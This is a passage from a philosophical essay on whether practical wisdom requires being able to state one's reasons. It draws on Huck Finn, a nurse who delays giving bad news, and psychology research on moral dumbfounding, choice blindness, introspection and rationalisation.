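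Holton mostly leaves these chapters out, because Twain seems to have stopped drawing Huck's character carefully by then. Many literary scholars read them as an allegory of how white Americans treated black Americans after the Civil War. If they are right, the chapters are weak evidence about what went on in Huck's mind on the river. But Huck's sympathy for the children's owner comes from the same chapter as the lie, so the doubt about Arpaly's reading doesn't depend on the ending.

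Holton thinks Huck set out convinced that he should turn Jim in, but no longer knew what was right by the time he lied to the two men. In a version that Twain prepared for a reading tour in 1895, Huck says as he paddles off that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Twain introduced the reading as a collision between a sound heart and a deformed conscience, and Holton argues that Huck could partly recognise his heart's promptings as moral. The published novel fits Holton's view less well, since Huck says on returning to the raft, "I knowed very well I had done wrong". Holton replies that Huck may mean only that he had done wrong by the standards of his conscience.

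Whichever reading is right, Huck's case differs from the nurse's. The nurse is sure that waiting was right but can't say why, whereas Huck, as Arpaly describes him, doesn't even know that he is doing right. Holton calls this moral blindsight, after patients who can avoid obstacles they are not aware of seeing. He thinks it is rare because people like to think well of themselves, so they will usually notice if a good reason is moving them. Sympathy also pushes people towards a matching moral belief, much as seeing something usually makes us believe it is there. If Holton is right, we should expect the nurse to know that she did well, as she does. But we should also expect her to have some inkling of the reason, which makes it less likely that she can say nothing about it.

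### Is reacting to a fact the same as acting for a reason?

If Arpaly's Huck had no idea that he was doing right, perhaps he did right only by accident. Zoë Johnson King argues, in Holton's summary, that people do a thing accidentally whenever they have no idea that they are doing it, and that accidental good deeds earn no moral credit. Holton answers with the example of riding a bicycle. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most cyclists do this without knowing it, but they don't do it by accident, because they have learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to.

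But the example also supports the critic. The cyclist reacts to facts about balance, but turning the handlebars to the right never seems to him like the thing to do, and he would probably deny that he does it. Cullity considers the objection that a person can react to a fact that is a reason without responding to it as a reason. A nurse whose voice dropped automatically whenever somebody near her was crying might soothe many people and deserve no more credit for it than the cyclist does for leaning.

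Cullity's second condition excludes both of them, because neither has any sense that there is a reason for what they do. But this only helps if we can tell such a sense from a mere urge, and Cullity leaves open how the two differ. One plausible difference is how people respond to new information. Suppose the colleague tells the nurse that the daughter is a doctor, had expected the news for months, and had kept quiet only out of politeness. If the nurse waited because she thought the family was stunned, she will be sorry and look harder next time, but if she just felt an urge to leave the room, she will feel it again.

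She could pass this test without being able to explain her action herself, but she has to follow what the colleague tells her and see that it bears on what she did. So someone who responds to a fact as a reason can probably recognise that reason when another person states it. This ability is on Hills's list, but it is weaker than the ability to explain.

Cullity doesn't mind if people reserve the phrase "responding to reasons" for those who have the reason explicitly in mind, since he mainly wants to know whether the wider kind of sensitivity can be good. Little depends on the phrase, because it was to the young Twain's credit that the killing seemed wrong to him, whatever we call his response.

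### One good act is not wisdom

Even if Arpaly is right about the lie, Huck is far from wise. Practical wisdom is a settled ability, and his good response hardly extends beyond Jim. Clarke notes that Huck later meets a dozen or so other slaves and shows no particular concern for any of them. Huck is also sorry to hear that Jim plans to free his own children. McDowell's virtuous person can tell which of several concerns should decide the matter. Holton, however, finds it easy to imagine Huck deciding differently that day.

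Clarke puts much of the blame on a decision Huck makes as soon as he is back on the raft. Huck thinks he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he resolves to stop worrying about right and wrong and do "whichever come handiest at the time". In Clarke's view, this decision leaves Huck with almost no chance of questioning slavery, even though he knows about abolitionists and knows that slavery is illegal in nearby states. Clarke concludes that people need conscious moral deliberation to discover that their assumptions are wrong.

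Clarke claims only that further thought would have given Huck a chance to discover that he was reasoning from a false assumption. One might object that deliberation had done Huck little good so far, since it led him to conclude that he should turn Jim in, and Jim escaped only because Huck couldn't get the words out. But Huck reached that conclusion by relying on the false assumption. He needed to ask what it was about Jim that made it impossible to betray him, and whether the same was true of Jim's wife. That would have been a step towards the third grade of articulacy, linking one case to others. Being able to explain Jim's goodness didn't help Huck when he finally did so, because his explanation was false. He decided that Jim was white inside, and this let him go on thinking that it was right to enslave everyone else.

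Huck isn't wise, so he is not a counterexample to the claim that practical wisdom requires the ability to state one's reasons. He is not strong evidence for the claim either, because his main fault is that he overlooks people, not that he can't describe what he notices. A counterexample would have to be someone who responds to moral reasons wherever she should but can't state them. The nurse comes closer, at least with families at a bedside.

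### Is it enough to point?

People can often state part of their reasons, but Ebels-Duggan (2017) holds in *Beyond Words* that they can have adequate reasons without being able to state them in full. She compares two students who both think, correctly, that Shakespeare is a great writer. One has memorised a list of great writers, and the other has read the plays and come to love them. The second student has better reasons, but however articulate he becomes, he can't give a complete account of them. If anyone could, she argues, an expert teacher could recite it to the first student, who would then be as well off as the second. She thinks the same is true of loving a person. Asking a man why he loves his wife makes sense, unlike asking what justifies his headache, but he can't answer in full.

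The argument from the teacher is not conclusive. A complete explanation of a joke may still leave the listener unamused. Similarly, the teacher might state every reason for admiring the plays, and the first student might still not feel their force. In that case, words would fail to convey the appreciation, but perhaps not the reasons. Ebels-Duggan also allows that the second student may be able to say something about what makes the plays so good. Her examples count much less against a demand for partial explanations than against a demand for complete ones.

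Hasselberger looks for a position between Annas, who expects virtuous people to give reasons, and Hubert Dreyfus, who thinks experts manage without them. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he proposes that skilled and virtuous people have a conceptual understanding of what they perceive, and that it goes beyond what they could state. This is a natural way to describe the nurse. She sees the daughter's expression as shock, not as an arrangement of muscles, and she can tell it from boredom and find out that she was mistaken. She is therefore using a concept, even if she could never define the look or say how she recognises it. On this view, we should expect her explanations to run out at some point. But if she sees the look as shock, it would be surprising if she had no words for it at all, so the view better fits a nurse who can say a little than one who can say nothing.

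Someone who has no name for a quality can still point to it. Cullity observes that a person who notices what several paintings have in common can say "that quality", and may only later call it "Turneresque". Suppose that a month after the first conversation, the nurse and her colleague are sitting with another stunned family, and the nurse murmurs, "That's why I waited." The colleague may not know whether "that" refers to the daughter's crying, the late hour, the son's glances at the door, or something else. If the nurse adds that it was the same with last week's family but not with the widow, who also cried, the colleague can at least rule out the tears. After enough examples she may be able to pick out such families herself, and if so, the nurse has conveyed her reason without describing it. McDowell thinks people learn many practices this way, from a few cases and an "and so on".

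This seems to count as the lowest grade of articulacy, since she has identified the feature that mattered. But not everyone who responds to reasons could do it. Before researchers interviewed them, the neonatal nurses could identify a baby that had an infection, but they could not point to the signs.

The colleague's original question was a little unfair because she asked it days later, when there was no family in the room for the nurse to point to. The nurse may have lacked only the opportunity to explain herself, not the ability. Asking her on the ward the next time it happens would be a better test. If she can then show what she is responding to, she meets the weakest version of the articulacy requirement, though not Annas's. If she can pick out only the family, and nothing about them, she may still be guided by a good reason, but nobody else can yet learn from her what it is.

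## Are the moral reasons people give the ones that moved them?

Suppose the colleague asks again a week later, and this time the nurse answers, "They hadn't taken in the first one yet." That is a good reason to have waited. It may also be a faithful explanation, one that names what produced her judgment. Or she may have worked it out later by asking herself why a sensible nurse would wait. In that case it is an after-the-fact reconstruction, which need not name what produced her judgment. She may be unable to tell which it is, because working out a plausible reason can feel like remembering one.

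### Where do explanations come from?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said no. In a similar survey with four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to prefer whichever was on the right.

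The two psychologists admit that some of these people may have denied the effect only to avoid looking silly, and that a hidden influence may have been only one cause among several. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". This doubled the chance, from 10 to 20 percent on average, that they would later give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Hardly any of the students mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said things like "My mother uses Tide", which may well have been part of the reason.

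An older finding they discuss is closer to ethics. Bibb Latané and John Darley showed that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses are present. Their subjects persistently denied that the other people present had influenced them, whether asked tactfully or bluntly.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people in these studies were judging what would plausibly lead someone to act that way, as an outsider might, rather than looking into their own minds. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file on a job applicant. Some files mentioned that she was attractive, had superb academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and others left these details out. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other women, who had not seen any file, guessed what effect such details would have.

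For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports matched the true effects almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For how much they liked the applicant, the readers' reports were no guide to the true effects (−0.31), and the outsiders went wrong in much the same way. Critics later reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them, so the study doesn't prove that people never have such access. But it does show why we learn so little from a plausible explanation. The nurse's new answer may be true, but anyone who had heard about the stunned family could have guessed it, so her saying it gives the colleague little new evidence.

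*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection against the usual reading of the stocking study. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the stockings and chose the last pair because it seemed finer, without knowing that its position made it seem so. That seems right, but the colleague wants to know what made the difference. If tiredness made the family look more stunned to the nurse than they were, an accurate account of her thoughts would leave that out.

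### Do people keep their verdicts after losing their reasons?

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* reports that the interview also included a story about cannibalism, the Heinz dilemma, and an invitation to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach. The researchers expected people to reason about Heinz but be unable to explain their reactions to the others.

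Most students said Julie and Mark had done wrong. When they mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they mentioned emotional harm, he reminded them that there hadn't been any. The proportion who approved rose only from 20 to 32 percent. Many of the rest said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, keeping a moral verdict without being able to give a reason for it. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) used it to argue that moral reasoning doesn't usually cause moral judgments, and that people instead have a quick intuition and then look for reasons to support it.

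But the students may not have believed the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but not that the sex would leave their relationship unharmed (25) or have no bad consequences (20).

The same researchers repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. After hearing that no harm had occurred or would occur, none changed their verdict, though most dropped the reasons they had given. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still thought that the siblings or people close to them would suffer. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressed, or had thought they were supposed to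 answer as if harm was impossible. Some had also given up a reason that the interviewer hadn't rebutted, which was that the act *could* have hurt someone. An act can be reckless even if no one is hurt, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to disapprove. Only 14 believed both that nobody was harmed and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these had said that Julie and Mark did wrong. In interviews, two of the four revised an answer and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded person.

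McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that one's judgment rests on it. They would count a reason only if the person also brings it up unprompted and applies it consistently in other situations. By these standards they still found dumbfounding. They also point out that the number fell from four to one only after an interviewer had pressed people to be consistent, so social pressure can remove dumbfounding as well as produce it. This criticism is fair, but their own test may exclude reasons that did move people. The neonatal nurses, for instance, relied on signs they mentioned only after detailed questioning.

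Dumbfounding also occurs outside Western universities. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave people four stories and several counterarguments to each. Participants then chose between saying that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, and that it was wrong but they couldn't think of one. Half of 42 Chinese students and 49 percent of 181 Indians chose the last answer at least once. For the story of Julie and Mark alone, 17 and 18 percent did. In a third sample, of 253 people mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, 9 percent chose it for a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother, and 19 percent for someone who pushes a man off a bridge to save five others.

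So some people do condemn an act while admitting they have no reason, though far fewer than the original interviews suggested. The survey didn't check whether people believed the supposedly harmless acts were harmless, so Royzman's explanation may account for some of these answers too. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn that taboo acts are wrong without discussing why, and so have no explanation ready when somebody asks. The nurse may be in a similar position if she learned when to wait by watching others. But she may instead be like the people in Royzman's interviews, and have a reason that she gave up on because her colleague kept pressing.

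### Which principles can people state?

Even a dumbfounded person can usually say something, such as "They're brother and sister", which meets the lowest grade of articulacy. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) observe in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* that Haidt never showed that his subjects were following any principle more complicated than "incest is wrong", which they could state.

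To find out which principles people follow, Cushman and his colleagues compared stories that differ in one respect. In several of them, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path, so that his body slows it down. Comparing Evan with three other characters shows whether people think each difference matters. Jeff could stop the man from falling and chooses not to, so he lets the harm happen rather than acting. Frank pushes the man with his hands, so he touches the victim. Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar onto a side track, knowing that this will also drop the man in front of it there, so he foresees the death as a side effect instead of using it as a means.

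The researchers had 332 people rate such stories online, and all three differences affected their ratings. They then showed people pairs of stories they had rated differently and asked why, counting an explanation as adequate if it named any real difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. People gave an adequate explanation 81 percent of the time when the difference was between acting and not acting, 60 percent when it was physical contact, and only 32 percent when it was between a means and a side effect. In this last case, many people said they couldn't explain their ratings, denied any moral difference, or offered a principle that didn't fit their own answers. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, studied the same distinction with a larger set of answers collected online.

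Some people said that they must have pressed the wrong button, or relied on facts that weren't in the story. A few of those who said they pressed the wrong button were probably right, since several of the differences in ratings were small. But people gave these two excuses almost twice as often after judging pairs about means and side effects as after judging pairs about acting and not acting. Slips should have been equally common in both, so Cushman and colleagues conclude that people made up at least some of the excuses on the spot.

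Many philosophers accept that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a foreseen side effect. The experiment doesn't show whether they are right. If they are, these people were responding to a morally important difference they couldn't state, much as Cullity and McDowell would expect, but if they are wrong, these people had a bias they couldn't detect.

The high figure for acting and not acting is hard to interpret because people may have noticed the difference only when they saw two stories side by side. They could then have given the right explanation without having reasoned from it earlier. Cushman and colleagues accept this possibility, and say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

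Physical contact produced a different pattern. People could often name it as the difference between the stories, but some then refused to defend it. One person who had judged pushing a man worse than pulling a lever wrote that the view "is hard to justify now". The touch had probably influenced this person's judgment, but they did not think it should have.

### Arguing for the other side

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, went further and asked people to explain moral opinions they had not expressed. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news. When they turned the page, a slip of paper came off the front sheet and stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering reversed versions of some statements.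 Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email would now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two reversed ones.

People noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one. Three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. People missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had marked the very end of the scale, and those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

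The same research group had found something similar with photographs. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how they showed people pairs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking why. People would explain why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

An argument for monitoring email can't be what led someone to oppose it. So the survey is very good evidence that a person can explain a moral opinion fluently, and apparently sincerely, without reporting what led to it. However, the respondent may not have made the argument up from nothing. Anyone who has thought about surveillance can say something for both sides, and she had what looked like her own mark in front of her.

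People also forget a mark they made on a scale more easily than something they did. If the colleague misremembered and asked why the nurse had told the family everything that evening, the nurse would probably say that she hadn't. Hall and colleagues think the results are a problem for Haidt too. If gut feelings produce moral judgments, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to people, but often they didn't.

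### A sound reason that changed nothing

Suppose the nurse postponed the conversation because she dreaded it. The next day, she realises that the family couldn't have taken in any more and that nothing had to be decided overnight. These are excellent reasons to have waited, but they aren't why she waited.

A reason causes a judgment if it helps to produce it, and justifies a judgment if it counts in favour of it. In this version of the story, the nurse's decision was caused by her dread, which did nothing to justify it. Her explanation is a reconstruction because the family's state played no part in causing the decision, but it is also a sound justification. The son can examine that justification without knowing when she thought of it, by asking whether his family really was stunned and whether that was a good enough reason to make them wait. To tell whether his family's state caused her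 decision, though, he would have to know whether she would have put off a calm family too.

The family's state could also have caused her decision without any reasoning. McHugh and colleagues complain that Haidt doesn't clearly separate the claim that reasoning causes judgments from the claim that reasons cause them. The nurse might see the daughter's face and wait, with no argument in between, and later work out correctly that seeing the face made her wait. Her explanation would then be reconstructed but accurate. Nisbett and Wilson allow for such cases because they think people accurately report what influenced them when it is also what common sense would suggest.

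Which kind of reason matters depends on what we want to know. A sound justification is enough to show that the family got the right treatment. But practical wisdom is a settled ability, so to judge whether the nurse has it, we need to know what moves her. She would feel the same dread with the next family, and might act on it, even if they were calm and had a flight to book.

### Is it useful to rationalise?

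Fiery Cushman later argued in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) that people benefit from making up reasons for what they have done. On his account, instinct, habit and social norms guide much of what people do. These often contain useful information, because evolution, experience or other people's experience has shaped them, but a person can't easily use a habit in reasoning. When she rationalises, she asks what beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them. They didn't cause what she did, but she can now use them to plan and to deal with new situations.

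For example, the nurse might have waited out of habit, one that twenty years on the ward had made a good one, and concluded afterwards that stunned people can't take in details. That conclusion could guide her with a patient who has just had his own diagnosis, a case her habit doesn't cover, and she could teach it to a trainee. A reason that began as a reconstruction would then become a cause of what she and others do.

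Jake Quilty-Dunn replied that much rationalisation serves to protect people's view of themselves as competent and good, by changing their attitudes after they have done something foolish or wrong. Quilty-Dunn accepts that this can be useful, mainly because it keeps people motivated, but denies that its function is to extract information from instincts and habits. A nurse who waited out of dread and then persuaded herself that families need time would learn nothing about families, but she would feel better and might put off the next family without guilt.

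Both things probably happen. Cushman's proposal works best when the habit is good and the person finds the reason that makes it good. Nisbett and Wilson's results cast some doubt on whether people find that reason. If people take their explanations from common sense, the nurse may give a reason that any outsider could have given, while her habit responds to signs that outsiders would miss. She would then have a new belief, but not the information in the habit. If she tried the belief out on other families and dropped it when it failed, she would at least discover the mistake. Some of the people who noticed that physical contact had swayed them did something like this when they decided that it shouldn't count.

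### Would a wise person do better?

The subjects in these experiments were students, shoppers and people out for a walk. Annas can say that most people are not very wise, so we should expect them to explain themselves badly. Most people's failure to meet a standard doesn't show that the standard is mistaken. Hall's survey also gives slight evidence that involvement helps. Politically active people noticed reversals more often when the statements concerned current issues than when they were general principles, perhaps because they had already worked out where they stood on those issues.

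The results partly support Stichter and McDowell, since people can follow a principle they can't state, and that principle may be a good one. But the bystanders who didn't help were also unaware that the number of other people in the room had influenced them, and that number was no reason to leave someone in distress. When the nurse said "It was not the moment," she might have been responding to the family's shock or to the end of her shift, and she might have felt as sure either way.

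A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of wisdom. Good explanations are easy to produce, and Hall's subjects gave them even for opinions they didn't hold. A bad explanation can still count against a person, as it would if the nurse said she had waited because the daughter was rude to her.

That is a problem for the articulacy requirement, because those subjects could state reasons and so would seem to meet it. To exclude them, Annas and Hills have to require that a wise person's explanations be sound and also give the reasons that moved her. They would probably agree, since both think that a virtuous person acts on her understanding and doesn't merely have it available afterwards. But then listening to the nurse isn't enough to tell whether she meets the requirement. Her colleague would have to watch her with other families, which is also how Stichter would decide whether a nurse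 who says nothing is wise.

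## What is gained and lost when people are asked for their reasons?

Someone who acted for a bad reason can still give a good explanation, so the colleague learns little about what moved the nurse by asking her why she waited. But people want explanations for other purposes too. Cullity finds articulacy valuable in four ways. It lets people show respect to those they affect, sharpens their moral sensitivity, helps them check their convictions, and can change what their actions express.

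### What an explanation can do

Cullity traces the duty to explain ourselves to the kind of beings we are. If a person breaks a man's arm, it makes sense for him to resent her and ask why she did it, but it would make no sense to resent a falling branch that did the same. By explaining herself, she accepts that he is entitled to ask. She therefore owes him an explanation even if she expects him to reject it, and she should give it beforehand when there is time. For choices that affect only oneself, Cullity thinks it is enough to respond well to the reasons, so the nurse can choose her own pension wisely without explaining her choice to anyone.

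If the nurse owes anybody an explanation for waiting, then, she owes it mainly to the family. Suppose she tells the son, "You hadn't taken in the first answer," and he hears this as an insult. She has stated her reason, but Cullity thinks she may have to try harder to explain it, though not indefinitely. She might tell him about the evening a doctor told her that her own father was dying and went straight on to describe how he would die. All she remembers of the description is the doctor's tie. If the son now sees why she waited, she has given him the explanation she owed, even though neither of them has stated the reason in general terms.

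This is why Cullity says that morality encourages articulacy but doesn't require it. A nurse who tries and fails to find the words may even deserve more credit than a colleague who finds them easily. But the son still doesn't have his answer. Nobody is to blame for that, but it is a good reason for a ward to have someone available to help nurses who struggle to explain their reasons.

Stories and examples can train a person's moral sensitivity, as a richer vocabulary can. So Cullity asks what we gain by naming a reason that we couldn't gain by pointing to it, and he answers with his last two values.

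One gain is that a stated reason can be checked. A person who loses an argument to somebody cleverer may be right to keep her conviction, since it can make more sense to distrust her own debating skills than to trust her opponent's moral judgment. But she has to ask why she should think she is right when she can't say what she is right about. If she keeps failing to find a reason, and other people deny that there is one, Cullity thinks she has grounds for doubt. He doesn't say how strong they are, because he also suspects that people are often better at acting well than at explaining why. Finding a reason may be less reassuring than he suggests, since the people in Hall's survey found reasons for opinions they didn't hold. The nurse would learn more by checking whether her reason fits what she did last month, when she may also have kept a calm widower waiting.

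Having the right concept can also change what an action expresses. A nurse may help families by explaining things to them out of habit. Once she thinks of explaining as something she owes to people entitled to ask, she can also use it to express her respect for them.

### Ethics has no scoreboard

Stichter argues that people press for moral reasons partly because ethics has no equivalent of winning at chess. Morality also matters more than chess, and people have to write much of it into laws and policies. A hospital's policy on giving bad news, for example, can't just tell staff to wait for the right moment.

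Stichter concludes that the demand for reasons comes from our needs and is not part of expertise itself. To test this, suppose ethics had the scoreboard it lacks, a screen on the ward that showed infallibly how well each nurse had judged during her shift. If this nurse had twenty years of perfect scores, her colleague would no longer need to ask for reasons to know whom to trust. It would also sound odd to say that the nurse had never been wise because she couldn't explain her scores. Annas and Hills could reply that the screen measures only her choices, and that wisdom includes understanding them. But then they need an argument about what wisdom is. They can't rely on our practice of asking moral experts for reasons, because the lack of a scoreboard already explains it. Even with the screen, the son could still ask why she had kept him waiting.

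The nurse has no clear measure of success either. In a passage from his 2018 book that Woodcock quotes, Stichter says that living well is too broad and vague a target for anyone to tell easily whether she is hitting it. He uses this to argue that practical wisdom is not a skill in its own right. But it also suggests that if results don't correct the nurse's mistakes, other people's questions may have to. Giving reasons would then help her become wise and stay wise, as well as help outsiders recognise her wisdom, though it would still be a means to wisdom and not a part of it.

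*The Skill Model* (2023) argues that we can learn about good practical reasoning from ordinary skills only to the extent that we judge those skills by standards that don't depend on the person who has them. A nurse who gives no reasons could meet such standards for telling families bad news, if they exist. Otherwise, comparing her with a chess master helps neither Annas nor Stichter very much.

### When a justification gets in the way

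A person can weaken some virtues by paying attention to them. Cullity's example is Stalin, who had a sentence added to his official biography saying that he never let the slightest vanity spoil his work. A subtler man might keep quiet about his achievements because he thinks a modest person would. He may just want a different kind of status. Even if he doesn't, he needs a motive for not boasting, and a really modest person doesn't need one. But as Cullity notes, this man's mistake is to act for the wrong reason, not to put the right one into words.

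Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of a justification that spoils an act. A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he thinks she is his wife, and also that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife, he has had what Williams called "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. The man can still state a reason, since "She's my wife" is a very good answer to anyone who asks why he saved her. He seems to go wrong in needing a general principle before he would act, and Annas doesn't require one.

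Explaining an act is also a separate act, and it can be a bad idea even when the original act was good. If the nurse had explained at length at the bedside why the family couldn't take in any more that evening, she would have added to what they had to absorb.

Cullity goes further and thinks that being unable to explain oneself is sometimes admirable. He cites interviews with people who risked their lives to rescue Jews from the Holocaust. One of them, Margot, said she didn't know why she had done it and that it was "pretty near impossible not to help". He assumes that such people could generally grasp and state the thought that others' needs are reasons to help, even though they couldn't produce it when an interviewer asked. He takes this inability as a guarantee that their attention was wholly on the people in danger. "Guarantee" is too strong, since a person may also be lost for words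 because she is shy or the memory is painful. And if the rescuers did have the general ability to state their reasons, they are not counterexamples to a requirement to have only that general ability. Cullity doesn't think that a more articulate rescuer, such as Raoul Wallenberg, was any worse.

### Lunch with a friend

In all these cases, the trouble comes from thinking about a justification or announcing it. Woodcock argues that just having one available can do harm. His example is a choice between taking a friend out to lunch and giving the same time and money to a stranger who needs food or medicine to survive.

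Suppose Ruth has lunch with an old friend on the first Friday of every month. She believes that she should help people in desperate need. She also believes, for good reasons, that a good life includes friends, and that it would be wrong to give strangers so much that she had no friends left. In March it occurs to her that the price of lunch would buy medicine that might save someone's life. One missed lunch won't end a friendship, so she cancels and sends the money. In April the facts are the same, and she reaches the same conclusion. By December she has cancelled ten lunches and lost her friend, although by her own principles she should have kept the friendship.

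Ruth's justification for loyalty covers her life as a whole, but whenever she consults it about a particular Friday, it implies that this lunch doesn't matter much. Woodcock suggests she might do better if she couldn't consult it then. Moral education might even include learning to keep some justifications out of mind, so that people attend to the friend in front of them.

Intellectualists usually reply that Ruth need only be able to give her justification if somebody asks. This doesn't satisfy Woodcock, because if she can call it to mind whenever she likes, she can also do so while putting on her coat.

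A better reply is that Ruth has understood only half of her own justification. Friendship depends on turning up regularly, even on days when she could do more good elsewhere, and that is a reason to go in March. Someone who understands saving for old age makes each month's deposit, though she knows that no single one will make much difference. If Ruth could explain this about friendship, she might be more loyal, not less. Woodcock could answer that the medicine would still matter more than the lunch each Friday, and that people tend to give in to that thought. This may be right, but it is a claim about human psychology, and he offers it only as a possibility. He also assumes that Ruth shouldn't have cancelled. Some people would say that she was right to cancel every time, and that losing a friend this way is sad but not wrong.

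Woodcock grants that we may want people to have their justifications available in calm moments, and objects only to the demand that they have them at all times. So his argument counts more against Hills's word "always" than against the idea that a wise person can give reasons. Even if he is right, Ruth could explain herself on a quiet Sunday, and on a Friday she could still say that her friend is expecting her. Only the general case for loyalty, which belongs to the higher grades of articulacy, would have to be unavailable to her then.

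Philosophers call a moral theory self-effacing if it sometimes tells people not to be guided by it. In another paper, Woodcock argues, as Simon Keller does, that virtue ethics is as vulnerable to this problem as its rivals, though many think it avoids it.

### Does giving reasons improve people's judgment?

The best-known experiments on this question are about strawberry jam and university courses. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences with experts' ratings of the same jams. The students tasted five jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons had a correlation of 0.55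 with the experts' ratings. For those who had, the correlation was 0.11, which is close to no relationship.

In a second study, 243 students chose courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. So did students who had to evaluate every feature of every course. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons leads people to base their decisions on features that are poor guides to quality, while evaluating every feature makes the options look more alike.

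Being asked for reasons could lead a nurse to make worse decisions. She might at first respond to people's faces, but if a colleague keeps asking for her reasons, she may settle on one that is easy to state, such as that it was late, and start to decide by the clock.

There are several reasons for caution about the jam study. The MIT Press Reader points out that ordinary people don't have the words that expert tasters use, and that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have relied on memory. In an early version, students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but there were only five of them. There seems to be no published direct replication. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also point out that a change of mind after thinking about reasons doesn't in itself show harm, because the new attitude might be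 better informed.

Later research has cast doubt on a stronger claim, that people make complex choices better if they don't think about them at all. In an early experiment on choosing between four imaginary cars, 60 percent of people picked the best one after solving anagrams, compared with 25 percent of those who spent the time deliberating. When another team tried this with almost 400 people, about 60 percent chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. So the jam study gives some reason to worry about putting preferences into words too early, but it is weak evidence for trusting intuition in general.

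Judging jam is also very different from making moral judgments. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments on moral dilemmas, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Each person judged 48 cases, consisting of 12 scenarios in four versions. The versions varied in whether the action would harm someone or prevent harm, and in whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This allowed the researchers to measure separately how much people responded to moral norms and to overall consequences.

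In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons before answering responded more strongly to the norms than people who answered intuitively. They were more willing to reject actions that caused harm and to accept actions that prevented it. The extra time they took didn't explain the difference, and people who spent time thinking about their intuitions didn't show the same effect. Thinking about reasons had no consistent effect on how much people cared about consequences.

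So reasons can change moral judgments, at least when people think about them beforehand. In earlier studies that Ng and colleagues describe, people who weighed reasons after deciding rarely changed their minds. But we have no expert ratings to check moral judgments against, as we do for jam. Someone who thinks only consequences matter would not agree that thinking about reasons had improved people's judgments.

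Political opinions seem harder to shift. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the UK and had half of them write down their reasons before stating their views on six issues. If this had made them think harder, their views should have become more stable over time, more consistent across issues and less polarised. On average, it had almost no effect on any of these. Views were very slightly more consistent in one sample, but not in a second. None of these measures shows whether an opinion is good, since a person can hold a bad one steadily for years. The participants also wrote their reasons alone, and nobody questioned them. Blumenau concludes that if discussing politics improves people's views, the improvement must come from something other than giving reasons in private.

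### Answering to someone else

Psychologists have also studied what happens when people have to answer to others, as the nurse does. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many experiments on people who expected to have to justify themselves. Accountability weakened some biases, strengthened others, and sometimes made no difference. It was most likely to make people think self-critically if they knew about it before forming an opinion, didn't know what their audience thought, and saw the audience as well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for their reasons. People who know what their audience wants to hear can simply say it, and those who have already committed to an opinion tend to look for arguments to defend it.

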